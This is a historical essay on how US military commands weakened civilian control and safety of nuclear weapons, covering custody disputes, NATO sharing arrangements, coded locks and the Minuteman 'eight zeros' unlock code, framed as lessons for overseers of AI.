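# How military hierarchies hid weaknesses in the control and safety of nuclear weapons, and what AI safety institutions can learn from it

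## Who held the weapons and who answered for their safety

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders order, permit or prevent the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, built the weapons from 1947 to 1975 and at first held them. The armed services planned and trained to use them, and took possession of most of the stockpile during the 1950s. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and land-based missiles from 1946 to 1992, had the leading role among them.

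From the 1950s onward, military commands resisted locks on their weapons, put off safety repairs, kept accident records from engineers who needed them, and gave their superiors assurances that the evidence did not support. Most of the proof comes from the United States, because most of the released documents are American. Institutions that oversee advanced AI face a similar problem, since they get much of their information about a system from the company that runs it.

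### The always/never requirement

Weapon designers had to meet the always/never requirement, which meant that a nuclear weapon must always work when properly ordered and must never detonate otherwise. Much of what an engineer does to meet one half of the requirement makes the other half harder to meet.

Take a switch between the battery and the detonators. Suppose, with invented figures, that it fails to close on command one time in a hundred and closes by accident one time in a thousand. Put two in series, so that current must pass through both, and the odds of an accidental firing fall to one in a million, but the bomb is now a dud about one time in fifty. Put them in parallel, so that either will do, and duds fall to one in ten thousand while the chance of an accidental firing doubles, to one in five hundred. (All of this assumes that the switches fail independently, and a fire can damage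 both at once.)

The real targets for reliability and safety were just as unequal. William Stevens spent three decades on nuclear weapon safety, most of them at Sandia, the US laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of weapons, including their safety devices and locks. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) recalls that the first designers had fissile material for only a few bombs, so they wanted fewer than one dud in fifty thousand and duplicated parts to achieve it. In the early 1950s, when material was more plentiful, a joint committee relaxed the target to one in a hundred. The accepted threshold for an accidental nuclear detonation became one in a million per exposure. On paper, the "never" target was therefore ten thousand times stricter. Daily service still favored readiness over safety, because a commander could demonstrate readiness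 every morning but nobody could observe a one-in-a-million risk.

Pentagon officials acknowledged among themselves that quick reaction and swift release were "not by any means compatible" with protection against inadvertent detonation or launch. The quotation comes from *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a document by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) that was top secret at the time.

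"Never" also covers several dangers that call for different defences. Safety means preventing accidents caused by a fire, a crash or a faulty part. Security means preventing theft and intrusion with fences, guards and identity checks. Use control means preventing unauthorised use, and Stevens defines it by the chance that, after security has failed, somebody who has the weapon can set it off. People have often offered one of these defences as a substitute for another. In January 1958, Air Force reviewers studying a new missile warhead noted that someone who knew its circuits could detonate it with some equipment and a little time, and they concluded that physical security was the main protection. Bob Peurifoy, the Sandia engineer in charge of the warhead's electrical system, refused to rely on guards and added a device to the warhead itself.

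### From civilian custody to military possession

Custody means legal and physical responsibility for a weapon, including control over who can reach it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilian commissioners, and only the President could direct a transfer to the armed forces. Congress had rejected an earlier bill that would have let serving officers sit on the commission, and instead gave the services a Military Liaison Committee. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), made up of nine senators and nine representatives, which could hold hearings and hire experts.

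The armed services asked for custody of the bombs almost at once. General Brereton, who chaired the liaison committee, wrote in November 1947 that the forces could be ready at all times only if they had "actual custody". General Kenneth Nichols made a better case the following spring. He argued that men who would use a weapon in battle must have handled, assembled and repaired it, and he warned in a memorandum that putting a function under "two masters" invites failure through confusion. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, answered that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain, and that his scientists also learned how to improve them through skilled inspection. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, refused to give up custody. In July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, President Truman sided with him and declared custody "the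 proper function of the civil authorities".

At the storage sites, military staff already far outnumbered the AEC's. Around 1950, the AEC had eleven employees at Site Baker, at Killeen in Texas, and the armed forces had about five hundred: two assembly teams of 77 technicians each, another 140 to 150 technical and administrative staff, and some 200 guards. Military personnel inspected, maintained and modified the AEC's bombs under AEC supervision. The commission had too few people to do the work itself and no plan to find more. The same was true at every other storage site.

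The AEC's custody still gave it some control, because a bomb of that period could not produce a nuclear explosion until somebody inserted a capsule of fissile material, and an AEC custodian kept the capsules. But the custodian was a junior civil servant on a site that military officers commanded. Stevens called him a "resident guest". He could keep control of the capsules only if several hundred soldiers were willing to respect his authority.

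The military then gained possession of the weapons in steps. In the summer of 1950, during the Korean War, Truman let the services hold bombs without capsules in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. In April 1951 he released a first small batch of capsules for Guam. Gordon Dean, by then the AEC's chairman, somehow found out about the military's request, telephoned the White House and learned that Truman had already decided. In 1953 President Eisenhower authorised enough capsules to match the bombs then at sea or on territory where Washington alone could decide.

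From 1955, Eisenhower kept weapons above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, in AEC custody even on military bases, so the AEC had to post civilians to SAC airfields and to ships. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, complained in April 1956 that this served no real purpose. He added that a civilian aboard a warship, even with a good cover story, might reveal to an enemy what the ship carried. Secrecy thus became an argument for removing the independent custodian. That autumn the two agencies replaced the civilians with the commanding officer of each base or ship, who became the AEC's custodian. The same officer now answered to SAC for having the bombs ready and to the AEC for withholding them. Eisenhower knew about this arrangement and extended it himself in February 1957.

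Two years later he ended the exception. After that transfer, the military held about 82 per cent of the stockpile, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), and the AEC kept only a central reserve. By 1966 the reserve was down to about 6 per cent. Glenn Seaborg, then the AEC's chairman, offered to give it up, which would save 36 posts and $293,000 a year. The AEC transferred the last weapons to the military on paper in 1967.

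Meanwhile, a design change had made civilian custody much less useful. In earlier weapons, the capsule of fissile material could be stored separately. When it was stored this way, an accidental nuclear explosion was impossible, and a deliberate one required somebody to get past the AEC's custodian. From 1957 the services received sealed-pit weapons, in which the fissile material sits permanently inside the high explosive. Preventing either kind of explosion then depended on switches, guards and procedures, most of them under military control.

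### Who could order a change

Los Alamos and a second laboratory at Livermore, California, designed the nuclear explosives, and Sandia designed nearly everything around them. All three worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Department of Defense stated how many weapons it wanted and what they had to do. The AEC proposed production rates and paid for the weapons, and the President made the final decision on the programme. The armed services bought and operated the aircraft, the missiles and the control equipment that connected them to the bombs.

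This division left responsibility for safety unclear. The AEC and the Defense Department signed their basic agreement on weapon development in January 1953, but Stevens notes that neither it nor a companion paper on missiles covered safety, security or use control. Eisenhower partly filled this gap in November 1956, when he made the Defense Department responsible for the safety and security of all weapons transferred to its bases. The department responsible for safety was therefore also the organisation under the greatest pressure to be ready. Sandia could build precautions into new designs, but changing equipment already in service required the operator's consent and often its money.

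In the late 1950s, Sandia criticized the control box that crews in almost every bomber used to arm their bombs. Two simple switch movements could arm a weapon, and making it safe again was harder than it should have been. Sandia designed a replacement, but the services, which had to buy and install it, declined to pay. SAC's aircraft got the new box in 1958, shortly after the command began keeping bombers on ground alert, so the refusal only delayed the replacement.

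Peurifoy's device was a switch that closed only under the forces of flight, so that a handler's mistake on the ground could not arm the warhead. The Air Force's safety reviewers endorsed it, but an Army officer working on the Jupiter missile raised a different objection, that a switch meant to close during re-entry might interfere with the warhead's own arming equipment. This was the always/never conflict in a single component. Sandia's engineers turned the device around so that it responded to the launch instead, but Stevens writes that the Army never accepted the need for it. Pride also played a part. Sandia's people called such devices "goofproofers", and according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtains declassified papers, Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

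Civilian control did not guarantee that safety came first, because the laboratories could make the same trade. When a safety switch ran into production trouble in the mid-1950s, Robert Poole, Sandia's vice president for development, told the engineers that a late delivery was unacceptable. They fixed the switch in time, but Stevens reads Poole's response as a willingness to give up some safety for the schedule.

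The military also largely controlled inspection. In 1957 the Air Force set up the country's first standing group for weapon safety studies, with a colonel as chair and officers as members. It completed thirteen studies in its first year. Sandia had a voting seat, but General Alfred Starbird, who ran the AEC's weapons division, thought the commission should advise and not vote. The agencies argued about this until early 1960, when they agreed that the AEC would have one vote and the laboratories would advise. The Army wanted to draw its reviewers from the committees developing each weapon. The AEC's Albuquerque office objected that people responsible for finishing a weapon should not also judge its safety.

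A Defense Department directive of June 1960 extended such studies to every nuclear weapon system. The goal was maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements". Reviewers had to confirm that each system had positive measures to prevent a nuclear yield in an accident, deliberate unauthorised arming or launch, and accidental arming or launch. For security, they had to confirm only that measures to keep it adequate existed. Inspectors from the service that held the weapons were responsible for checking whether the fences and badge checks worked.

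From 1954 the law also required the Defense Department, like the AEC, to keep Congress's JCAE fully and currently informed, even about pending matters. In 1960 members of the committee accused the department of failing to do so. All these outside reviewers could examine only what they knew existed. In the late 1950s SAC began to keep part of its bomber force on the ground fully fuelled and loaded, with capsules already in the bombs' insertion mechanisms. Stevens writes that the AEC did not know of the change. The safety studies covered only the new sealed-pit bombs until the older bombs' capsules, which were physically hot, caused reliability problems that drew the reviewers' attention to those bombs. By the standards of the time, the older bombs were not safe enough for peacetime alert.

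### Secrecy and reporting

Secrecy made gaps of this kind easy to create. Information about weapon design has its own legal category, Restricted Data. Information about the military use of weapons is called Formerly Restricted Data, but it is still secret. To see either, a person must have a clearance and also show a need to know, meaning that a particular task requires the information. When officials briefed Truman on the stockpile in April 1947, they left the number of bombs blank on the page, and Lilienthal told him the number aloud. There were about thirteen, none of them assembled, and Truman was shocked. Under Eisenhower, officials split each authorisation to station weapons abroad into two papers, one with the text and one with the numbers, and the President's aide General Andrew Goodpaster held the numbers.

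There was a real reason for such care. In 1961 Stevens himself worried that the military's technical manuals were thorough enough to teach a saboteur how a weapon worked, and he recommended that fewer people receive them. But the same rules kept facts from people responsible for safety. When Carl Carlson of Sandia set out in the late 1950s to learn from past accidents, he found little data and no system for telling engineers about future ones. Stevens later prepared a version of his book on the history of these efforts for wider circulation inside the weapons community, but the Department of Energy then raised its classification to secret. The National Security Archive requested it in 2014 and published a censored copy in 2022.

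American officials have had a policy since the late 1950s of neither confirming nor denying publicly that nuclear weapons are at any particular place. The policy helps keep enemies from learning which sites to target and spares allied governments embarrassment. It also gives spokesmen a reason to say nothing about an accident.

One standing safeguard within the services was the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. Stevens credits Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, a member of the early Air Force study groups, with the insight behind the rule, that hardware alone could not make the weapons safe enough and that the conduct of the people handling them had to count as part of the system. A Sandia report of October 1961 recommended that there be "no single individual allowed access to a weapon". Bomber cockpits were given a version of the rule,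 a separate switch that a second crew member had to use to confirm the intent to release a bomb. The rule can stop a lone saboteur or catch one person's mistake, but it does little against a fault in the weapon that neither person knows about.

When something goes wrong, the unit grades the event, and the grade determines how far up the chain of command it must be reported. Reporting therefore depends heavily on the judgement of the unit that had the mishap. A Broken Arrow is a serious accident, such as the loss or destruction of a weapon. A Bent Spear is a less serious but still significant incident. In 2007, for example, the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot to Barksdale and left them unguarded for hours. A Dull Sword is the Air Force's term for a minor reportable safety incident or deficiency.

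### Concealment, ignorance and disagreement

An overseer may lack a fact, or be unmoved by it, because of concealment, ignorance or sincere disagreement. Concealment means choosing to keep a known weakness from someone entitled to know about it. Ignorance involves no such choice, because either nobody looked for the weakness or the person who knew about it had no way to tell the person who needed to know. In a sincere disagreement, both sides have the facts but weigh them differently, as the Army and Sandia did over the flight switch. These distinctions affect which remedies can work, since a legal duty to disclose does nothing about a hazard that nobody has tested for, and more testing does not settle an argument about how much readiness is worth.

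In many cases it is hard to tell whether anyone deliberately concealed information. SAC knew that it had put older bombs on alert, and the AEC had a strong claim to be told because it was still responsible for the largest of the dispersed weapons. Stevens's account of the episode is enough to establish that the AEC did not know, but it does not identify anyone who decided to withhold the information, and the need-to-know rules could have kept the AEC uninformed without such a decision. An order, a memorandum or a witness would be needed to show deliberate concealment.

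## American bombs on allied bases and the demand for locks

As the armed services took over the American stockpile in the 1950s, they placed part of it on bases that other countries ran. General Lauris Norstad, who commanded both NATO and American forces in Europe, proposed the arrangement early in 1957, and NATO's heads of government approved it that December. Allied forces would operate the aircraft and missiles, while the United States would keep the nuclear weapons nearby and release them only on the President's authority. By 1961 about 500 warheads were in Europe for allied use.

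American law barred giving the weapons themselves to an ally in peacetime. In January 1958, when the Eisenhower administration wanted Congress to loosen the Atomic Energy Act, General Herbert Loper of the Defense Department told the JCAE that allies could load the non-nuclear parts of a bomb onto their aircraft, but Americans would hold the nuclear component until the President authorised its release. Within two years, some allied aircraft and missiles stood on alert with complete weapons attached, ready to launch in fifteen minutes.

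The committee had trouble finding out what had changed. Its staff director, James Ramey, wrote in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the Defense Department did not officially tell the committee about the "two-key" system until it asked. Under that system, an American officer and an allied officer each held a key to a missile with an American warhead. The law required the department to report even pending matters, but the department's own procedures called for reports only on "significant" matters and only after it had made a final decision. The department still classified the two-key system as secret after newspapers had printed photographs of it.

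### The visit that Norstad stopped

The State Department also wanted to see the sites. It had negotiated the agreements with allied governments, and it had to assure other countries that the weapons were under American control. In June 1960 it arranged for John Millar, its officer for the atomic stockpiles, to tour some of the sites. The Defense Department cabled Norstad's headquarters to ask it to cooperate. Norstad objected, and in early July the State Department called off the visit.

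The two sides made their arguments in letters attached to the State Department's *John Millar's Trip to Visit NATO Atomic Stockpile Sites* (1960). Raymond Thurston, a diplomat at Norstad's headquarters, argued on the general's behalf that European officers would notice a State Department visitor and wonder why he had come. He said that Norstad already answered for the sites to the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Department, and that only the military could know from day to day what went on there. Thurston added that if the State Department began to inspect, the JCAE's staff might want to do the same. Livingston Merchant, the under secretary for political affairs, argued that his department had to judge for itself whether the arrangements were lawful, and that nothing could replace first-hand observation. The Pentagon could not supply the details because it left them to the commanders in the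 field.

Thurston had a fair complaint about procedure. Millar's explanation of his trip reached Norstad's headquarters only on the day he left Washington, and the earlier cable had said little about its purpose. Norstad also offered to obey any directive that the State and Defense Departments agreed on. The letters show that Norstad could keep out a civilian official who had a legitimate reason to look, and that the official's own department gave way, but not that Norstad was hiding a weakness he knew about. It was suggested that Millar instead visit stores for American forces, where nobody disputed who had custody.

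### What the committee found

The JCAE did not give way, and in November and December 1960 Representative Chet Holifield, who became its chairman the following year, took four other members to more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. John Graham of the AEC went with them. That year the committee had also asked two weapon scientists who consulted for it, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and John Foster of Livermore, to look into devices that could keep a weapon from working without permission.

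On 15 February 1961 Holifield sent the resulting report to President Kennedy, who had been in office for less than four weeks. In his covering letter for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), he warned of unauthorised use and accidental detonation under the "fictional" custody system. He also singled out the Jupiter missile bases in Italy and Turkey, and accused the Defense Department of failing to give the committee the information the law required.

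In the United States, base commanders had already acted as the AEC's custodians of weapons that they themselves were supposed to use. Ramey called such arrangements "fictions" and asked whether the government was now extending them to foreign countries. At a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Holifield explained what he had meant by "fictional". Americans had kept "technical custody", he said, but for all practical purposes had turned the weapons over to friendly nations. He feared espionage and sabotage where a government was unstable, and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which local officers seized the bombs.

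The report proposed new means of arming and disarming weapons, separate American communications, and American vehicles that could carry warheads away in an emergency without local help. It opposed building the Jupiter sites in Turkey and suggested missile submarines as a substitute. It also laid out options for the future, from complete American possession of the weapons to their outright transfer to individual allies. The committee wanted Congress to make that choice openly instead of leaving it to military practice.

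### One custodian and his pistol

Some State Department officials suspected that the members had found what they hoped to find. A second inspection, in April 1962, provided a check on the members' findings. Five Defense Department officials and four from the AEC visited ten allied facilities, accompanied by one observer from the JCAE's staff and two from the State Department. One of the State Department observers recorded his impressions in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962).

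At a German air force base, he saw two fighter-bombers on alert. The German air force controlled the fenced area around them, and the American inspectors could enter only after the base commander received permission from his German superiors. One American custodian stood by each aircraft with a pistol, which he could use only to defend his own life or if the Germans asked him to. A German guard with a machine pistol stood almost beside him.

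A circle painted on the pavement around each aircraft marked the area that nobody could enter alone. The designers of this two-person rule had expected two Americans to watch each other, but here the second person was the German guard, who watched the American. Once a bomb was on an alert aircraft, the only step left was for the pilot to arm it in the air.

The Americans had more control over the bunkers where they kept the other bombs. A custodian guarded the gate, each bunker had two locks, and an alarm rang in the gatehouse. But if something went wrong, the custodian had to call a seven-man German team posted just outside the gate. The team could enter only with the American night commander, who needed seven minutes to get there.

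The Jupiter missiles stood upright with their warheads on. One American walked around three missiles to keep the warheads under "surveillance", while an American officer in the launch van wore the keys needed to fuel and fire them. The host country's crew operated the equipment that lowered a missile to the ground, so the Americans could not reach the warheads without the crew's help. The observer called American custody of these warheads "essentially symbolic". He noted that protection was much stronger at the main base's storage area, where warheads were rarely present and there was nothing to launch them.

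The Air Force could have done this differently. At the Army's sites, the warheads were stored apart from the rockets and guns, and the American custodians were guards who could use their weapons to stop an intruder. Practice was also stricter in the United States. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) records that the National Guard manned over half of the country's active air-defence units in 1969, but could not hold the nuclear warheads because guardsmen did not work for the Defense Department. At each Guard site, a separate detachment controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead.

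In August 1961 the State and Defense Departments had defended the legality of the European arrangements in a joint memorandum, partly on the grounds that Americans controlled access to the weapons and were responsible for their "guardianship and safekeeping". The observer found that neither was true at the Air Force's alert sites. Letters between the AEC and the Pentagon's liaison committee in 1958 had set a lower standard, requiring only enough American control that anyone taking a weapon without authority would have to use force. He remarked drily that a threat of force, without physical contact, now seemed to meet that standard.

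He concluded that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to the attached weapons, and that the United States had no effective plan to stop them. He was concerned that an ally might deliberately seize weapons during a crisis with the Soviet Union if it wanted to fire and Washington did not. He reported no sign that any ally planned this. The AEC officials who had made earlier visits thought conditions had improved. The crews at the Jupiter sites probably could not have retargeted the missiles.

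The inspection proves that the legal memorandum was wrong about the alert aircraft and the Jupiters, but not that its drafters lied. At least some of those who vouched for the system may not have known how it worked. The State Department helped write the memorandum a year after Norstad had kept the department's officer away from the sites, and the department's observer wrote in 1962 that he could hardly reconcile what he saw with the original impression of how American forces would keep custody.

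### How a coded lock works

Agnew's answer was an electronic device with a master control in American hands. This work led to the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that keeps a weapon from being armed until somebody enters the right code. Unlike a fence or a guard, the lock goes wherever the weapon goes, so an officer who seized a bomb could not promptly use it.

The simplest lock is a mechanical combination lock that blocks a part needed for arming. It is cheap and easy to understand, but whoever uses the weapon in the field has to know the combination. In May 1962, Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described the next step: an electro-mechanical lock that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would operate. He also wanted designers to build an improved lock into the electronics of every future weapon. A coded switch deep inside a weapon is much harder to reach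 or bypass than a lock on the outside.

Later coded switches also limited the number of tries. Suppose that a lock takes four digits and allows unlimited attempts. A person who enters a new code every ten seconds will get through all ten thousand in about 28 hours. If the lock takes six digits and shuts down after ten wrong codes, the same person has one chance in 100,000 of opening it. (These figures are invented.) However, a tired crew that keeps mistyping a valid code can also trigger the shutdown and disable its own weapon.

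State Department officials debated what the locks could do before any existed. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a National Security Archive commentary reprinted by OpEdNews, summarises their papers. A mechanical lock would hinder unauthorised use, but would not stop commanders in the field from firing too early. An electronic lock could prevent both, though the officials thought it was years away. One official, Pender, pointed out that neither kind would stop an ally from seizing or gaining access to a weapon. The lock would probably remove the main motive for seizure, but might not resolve the legal dispute with the JCAE.

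A PAL also cannot stop someone who has both the weapon and the code, so its value depends on who holds the codes and how early they release them. It cannot keep thieves from studying a weapon or salvaging its material, and it does not protect the explosive inside from fire. Because a PAL only controls use, most of a weapon's safety and security has to come from other measures.

### The military's case

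The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw little need for change. In a paper from this period, they found everything about custody, control and security satisfactory, according to the Archive's commentary. The inspections of 1960 and 1962 make that judgment hard to defend.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave the JCAE a much better argument on 18 September 1962, shortly before he took up Norstad's post in Europe. He accepted that PALs could be useful where foreign troops might get hold of a weapon. But he warned that a device "hurried through" could in effect disarm his own side. Communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and an explosion might destroy the headquarters that was supposed to send the codes, leaving American troops with weapons they could not use.

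The size of this problem depends much more on radio communication than on the lock's reliability. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lock given the right code opens 999 times in a thousand, but that in wartime the code reaches a unit only nine times in ten. About one weapon in ten stays locked, almost always because the code did not arrive. A commander can reduce these failures by distributing codes in advance, but every additional code holder makes the lock less useful against a rebellious or frightened officer.

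Communications in Europe gave Lemnitzer good reason to worry. Holifield recalled a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. In April 1962 the inspectors had heard that a direct radio link between headquarters and the custodians was still incomplete, and the State Department's observer noticed some confusion at headquarters about the messages that would release the weapons. The batteries in early PALs could also run down without warning, so even a unit with the right code could not be sure of unlocking its weapons.

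Lemnitzer's objection was therefore a sincere disagreement about the always/never requirement, and he made it openly to the people who had asked for the locks. It was a reason to improve the radios and batteries and to test the devices before relying on them, but it did not show that one man with a pistol was an adequate substitute for locks.

The committee agreed with him about American forces. Holifield complained that the administration had gone further than the members intended by wanting locks on weapons aboard American ships and wholly in American hands. He thought the locks would make those weapons needlessly hard to use. He and his colleagues had gone to Europe worried about foreign colonels, and they did not have the same worry about American officers.

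### Kennedy's order

After Kennedy took office, the government largely stopped sending new weapons to allied forces while it studied how to protect them. It decided to resume before any locks were ready. On 1 May 1962, a week after the inspectors finished their tour, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric explained the plan to the JCAE's senior members. About a thousand more warheads would go to Europe for allied forces: 125 for strike aircraft, 420 for the battlefield and 480 for air defence. When Holifield asked about the locks, Gilpatric answered that they would not be installed before the weapons were sent.

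In the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), the officials said that the United States had encouraged its allies to buy aircraft and missiles that needed nuclear warheads, and that withholding the warheads now would look like bad faith. Gilpatric conceded that this was putting the cart before the horse. The Jupiters would get locks first, starting that summer, followed by the bombs for strike aircraft and two types of Army missile.

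A member of the committee's staff asked whether the administration would tell the public how custody worked on the alert aircraft. The staff member was told that it had done so in general terms, but that giving details would be undesirable at least until the locks had made American custody more effective. Here officials knew of a weakness and chose to keep its details from the public, but they did not hide it from the committee, whose leaders were in the room and did not ask for a delay.

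On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, an order to the heads of the agencies concerned. It committed the government to obtain PALs for all nuclear weapons already sent or due to be sent to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. According to the Archive's account, also reprinted by OpEdNews, the narrowest option Wiesner had given Kennedy would have covered only the Jupiters and the weapons assigned to allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the broadest, which also covered weapons based in Britain and those of naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. The aim was to prevent unauthorised use by anyone, including an "individual psychotic", and premature use by troops under pressure.

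Kennedy thus rejected the committee's distinction between foreign and American hands, but only in and around Europe. The order did not reach SAC's bombers in the United States or its Minuteman missiles, whose launch codes have a separate history. Engineers also could not fit a lock to every weapon the order did cover. One exception was the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that infantry fired from a recoilless gun. It was meant for the front line and was light enough for a few soldiers to move. Ten days after Kennedy signed the order, a senior State Department official reported that the Defense Department had expected to put PALs on the Davy Crockett, but that they had turned out to be too heavy, which left it without the new protection.

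The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks. By September 1962 Holifield thought security at the allied sites had greatly improved, with better selection and training of the American custodians. But he told Lemnitzer that "the fiction of possession" persisted, especially on the alert aircraft. He said most members of Congress believed the military was carrying out the law as they had passed it, and his committee could not go on letting them believe it. If the old idea of possession no longer suited operations, he said, the government should ask Congress to change the law.

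### Greece, Turkey and Britain

Fitting the locks took well over a decade. In July 1974 Greek officers backed a coup on Cyprus, Turkey invaded the island, and the two NATO members, both with American nuclear weapons on their soil, came close to war. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, found that some of the tactical weapons in Europe still had no PALs, twelve years after Kennedy's order. The United States took its bombs off the alert aircraft in both countries and moved them into storage.

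The danger Holifield had described was now a practical one, but he had worried about rebels and infiltrators, and here two allied governments might each have had a motive to take a weapon or to deny one to the other. No public record shows that either tried, so the crisis did not test whether a lock would have held. It showed how little time Washington might have to make up for missing locks, and that in an emergency it preferred to separate the bombs from the aircraft, much as Loper had promised in 1958.

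Britain, which built its own weapons, reportedly put no coded lock on the WE.177, a bomb used by both the Royal Navy and the Royal Air Force. The BBC programme *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that crews armed it with a simple key and needed no code from anyone else. According to papers the programme found in the National Archives, the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, had recommended PALs in the 1960s. The Navy replied that it would be invidious to suggest that its senior officers might disobey clear orders.

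Trusting officers in this way had a practical advantage, because a weapon without a coded lock still works after the capital has been destroyed. But the Navy's argument concerned the character of its officers, and a lock also protects against a thief or an intruder who has got past the guards. It can also stop an honest officer from acting on a false or garbled order, since he cannot arm the weapon until someone else supplies the code. The Royal Air Force retired its last WE.177s in 1998, reportedly still without coded locks.

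## The Minuteman unlock code of eight zeros

Kennedy's order for coded locks did not cover SAC's long-range missiles in the United States. Most of these were soon Minutemen, which first stood ready in underground silos in October 1962 and grew in number to 1,000. Minuteman had its own lock, but a former launch officer said decades later that every crew knew the code because it was eight zeros. If that is true, the lock is the clearest American case of nominal compliance, in which an organisation installs a required safeguard but runs it in a way that makes it ineffective.

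The officer was Bruce Blair, who served on Minuteman crews in the early 1970s and later became a nuclear security scholar at Princeton. He told the story in a column, *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), and restated it more exactly in Blair (2015). Before 1977, he wrote, a panel in each underground launch centre had to show 00000000 before the crew turned their keys. The crew knew the number, and the missiles would not accept a launch command without it.

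### What a crew needed for a launch

*Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (Hallsell, 2021) describes squadrons of fifty missiles with five launch centres, in each of which two officers watched over ten missiles. Launching took two steps. The first, enabling a missile, prepares it to accept a launch command, which Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article on present practice, compares to cocking a pistol. In the second, both officers turn their keys at the same moment, which sends a "launch vote". According to the article, a launch takes votes from two crews. According to Blair's *Mad Fiction* (2014), however, a single crew's vote takes effect after at least half an hour if no other surviving crew vetoes it.

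These steps had other safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'Peace Through Deterrence' in Underground Bunkers*, the keyholes were about twelve feet apart, too far for one person to turn both keys. The keys lay in a red box with two locks, one for each officer. The University of Arkansas Press' *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016) also describes seals on the enable panel and its switch, which officers checked at every change of crew. A broken seal would show only afterwards that somebody had used the switch.

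HuffPost pointed out that a launch also involved verified launch codes, which presumably were not all zeros. But the crews used those codes to check that an order was genuine, so officers who meant to launch without an order did not need them. Someone outside could have kept physical control at the enabling step by withholding a number that the crews did not have.

### The panel and the checklist

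Blair's best evidence is the version of the Air Force's unclassified Minuteman operating manual that took effect in June 1973. As Blair quotes it, the manual describes a "launch enable panel" with eight thumbwheels, small numbered dials that the crew kept at 00000000 "under normal conditions". Below them was a triangular switch. Turning it 45 degrees made a "secure code" available to another panel, which sent the enable command to the missiles.

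In step 5 of the launch checklist, a crew member moved the switch to "enable". The checklist did not mention an unlock code or include a step for dialling in a number first. If the dials normally stood at zero and nobody had instructions to change them, they would still stand at zero during a launch. Blair says they did, based on his own service, and that thousands of other former officers could confirm it. He also remembers a checklist instruction to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled in another digit. He does not quote it from the manual, so the only evidence for it is his memory, but the rest of the argument holds without it.

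In the March 1978 manual, the dials on a new panel rested at a repeated "P7", and a new step, 16A, required a crew member to "insert unlock code" before turning the switch. Blair says this is the first reference to unlock codes in a series of launch checklists going back to 1962. Crews now received the code in the launch order itself and could not launch the missiles without it.

The new panel took the code away from the crews, but the President does not seem to have had sole control of it. The Los Angeles Times later reported that only the President or his successors had the enabling numbers, but the Air Force's own article says that the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes.

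### Why SAC changed the panel

SAC made the change to save money on crews. In Minuteman's early days both officers on duty had to stay awake, so two crews shared each site. One worked underground while the other rested above, usually in twelve-hour shifts over three days. A programme called Rivet Save ended this arrangement. According to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting*, it let one officer sleep inside the launch centre, shortened a tour of duty from 36 hours to 24, and cut the number of crew members by a third.

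The two-person rule works only if the second person is awake, so SAC needed another way to restrain the officer still at the controls. According to SAC's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, SAC first had to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the centre. It would then install a panel that could enable the missiles only after the crew received an unlock code from outside.

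This passage is the strongest evidence in the dispute. SAC's own historians wrote in 1978, long before anyone argued in public about the zeros, that the launch centres had held the enable code until then. A crew had everything it needed for a launch within reach, so the protection against an unauthorised launch came from the officers themselves, the crews in other centres and the rules.

Blair, a former crew member, says that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force knowingly ignored it. The passage he quotes from the SAC history neither confirms nor contradicts this. If he is right, one officer was often awake alone with equipment that could enable the missiles, and SAC installed a technical barrier only when it wanted to officially allow crews to sleep. Sleeping on shift has since become routine. *In Silent Alert* (2013), an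 article in the Air Force's magazine *Airman*, describes an officer taking a turn to sleep a few hours into a shift.

Blair's earlier column suggests that his own campaign led to the change. After he left the Air Force in 1974, he pressed it to consider the risk that terrorists might seize a launch centre, first by letter and then through members of Congress. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article on the subject, and the column then reports that "the locks were activated in 1977". His campaign may have helped, but the SAC history gives the sleeping crews as the reason, and Blair adopted that explanation in 2015.

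### The Air Force's denial

The story of the zeros spread widely online at the end of 2013, and Congress asked the Pentagon to explain. In a document that became public in January 2014, the Air Force answered that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force added that the missile had to be enabled and then commanded to launch from two separate centres, with codes that the centres did not store.

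The sentence about the zeros may be literally true. The 1973 manual distinguishes the dials from the "secure code" that the panel released when a crew member turned the switch. If the equipment stored the real enable code, and the zeros were only the dial setting that let the switch release it, no missile ever received eight zeros. SAC's reference to removing a code from the launch centre fits this reading, although neither document specifies what signal went to the missiles.

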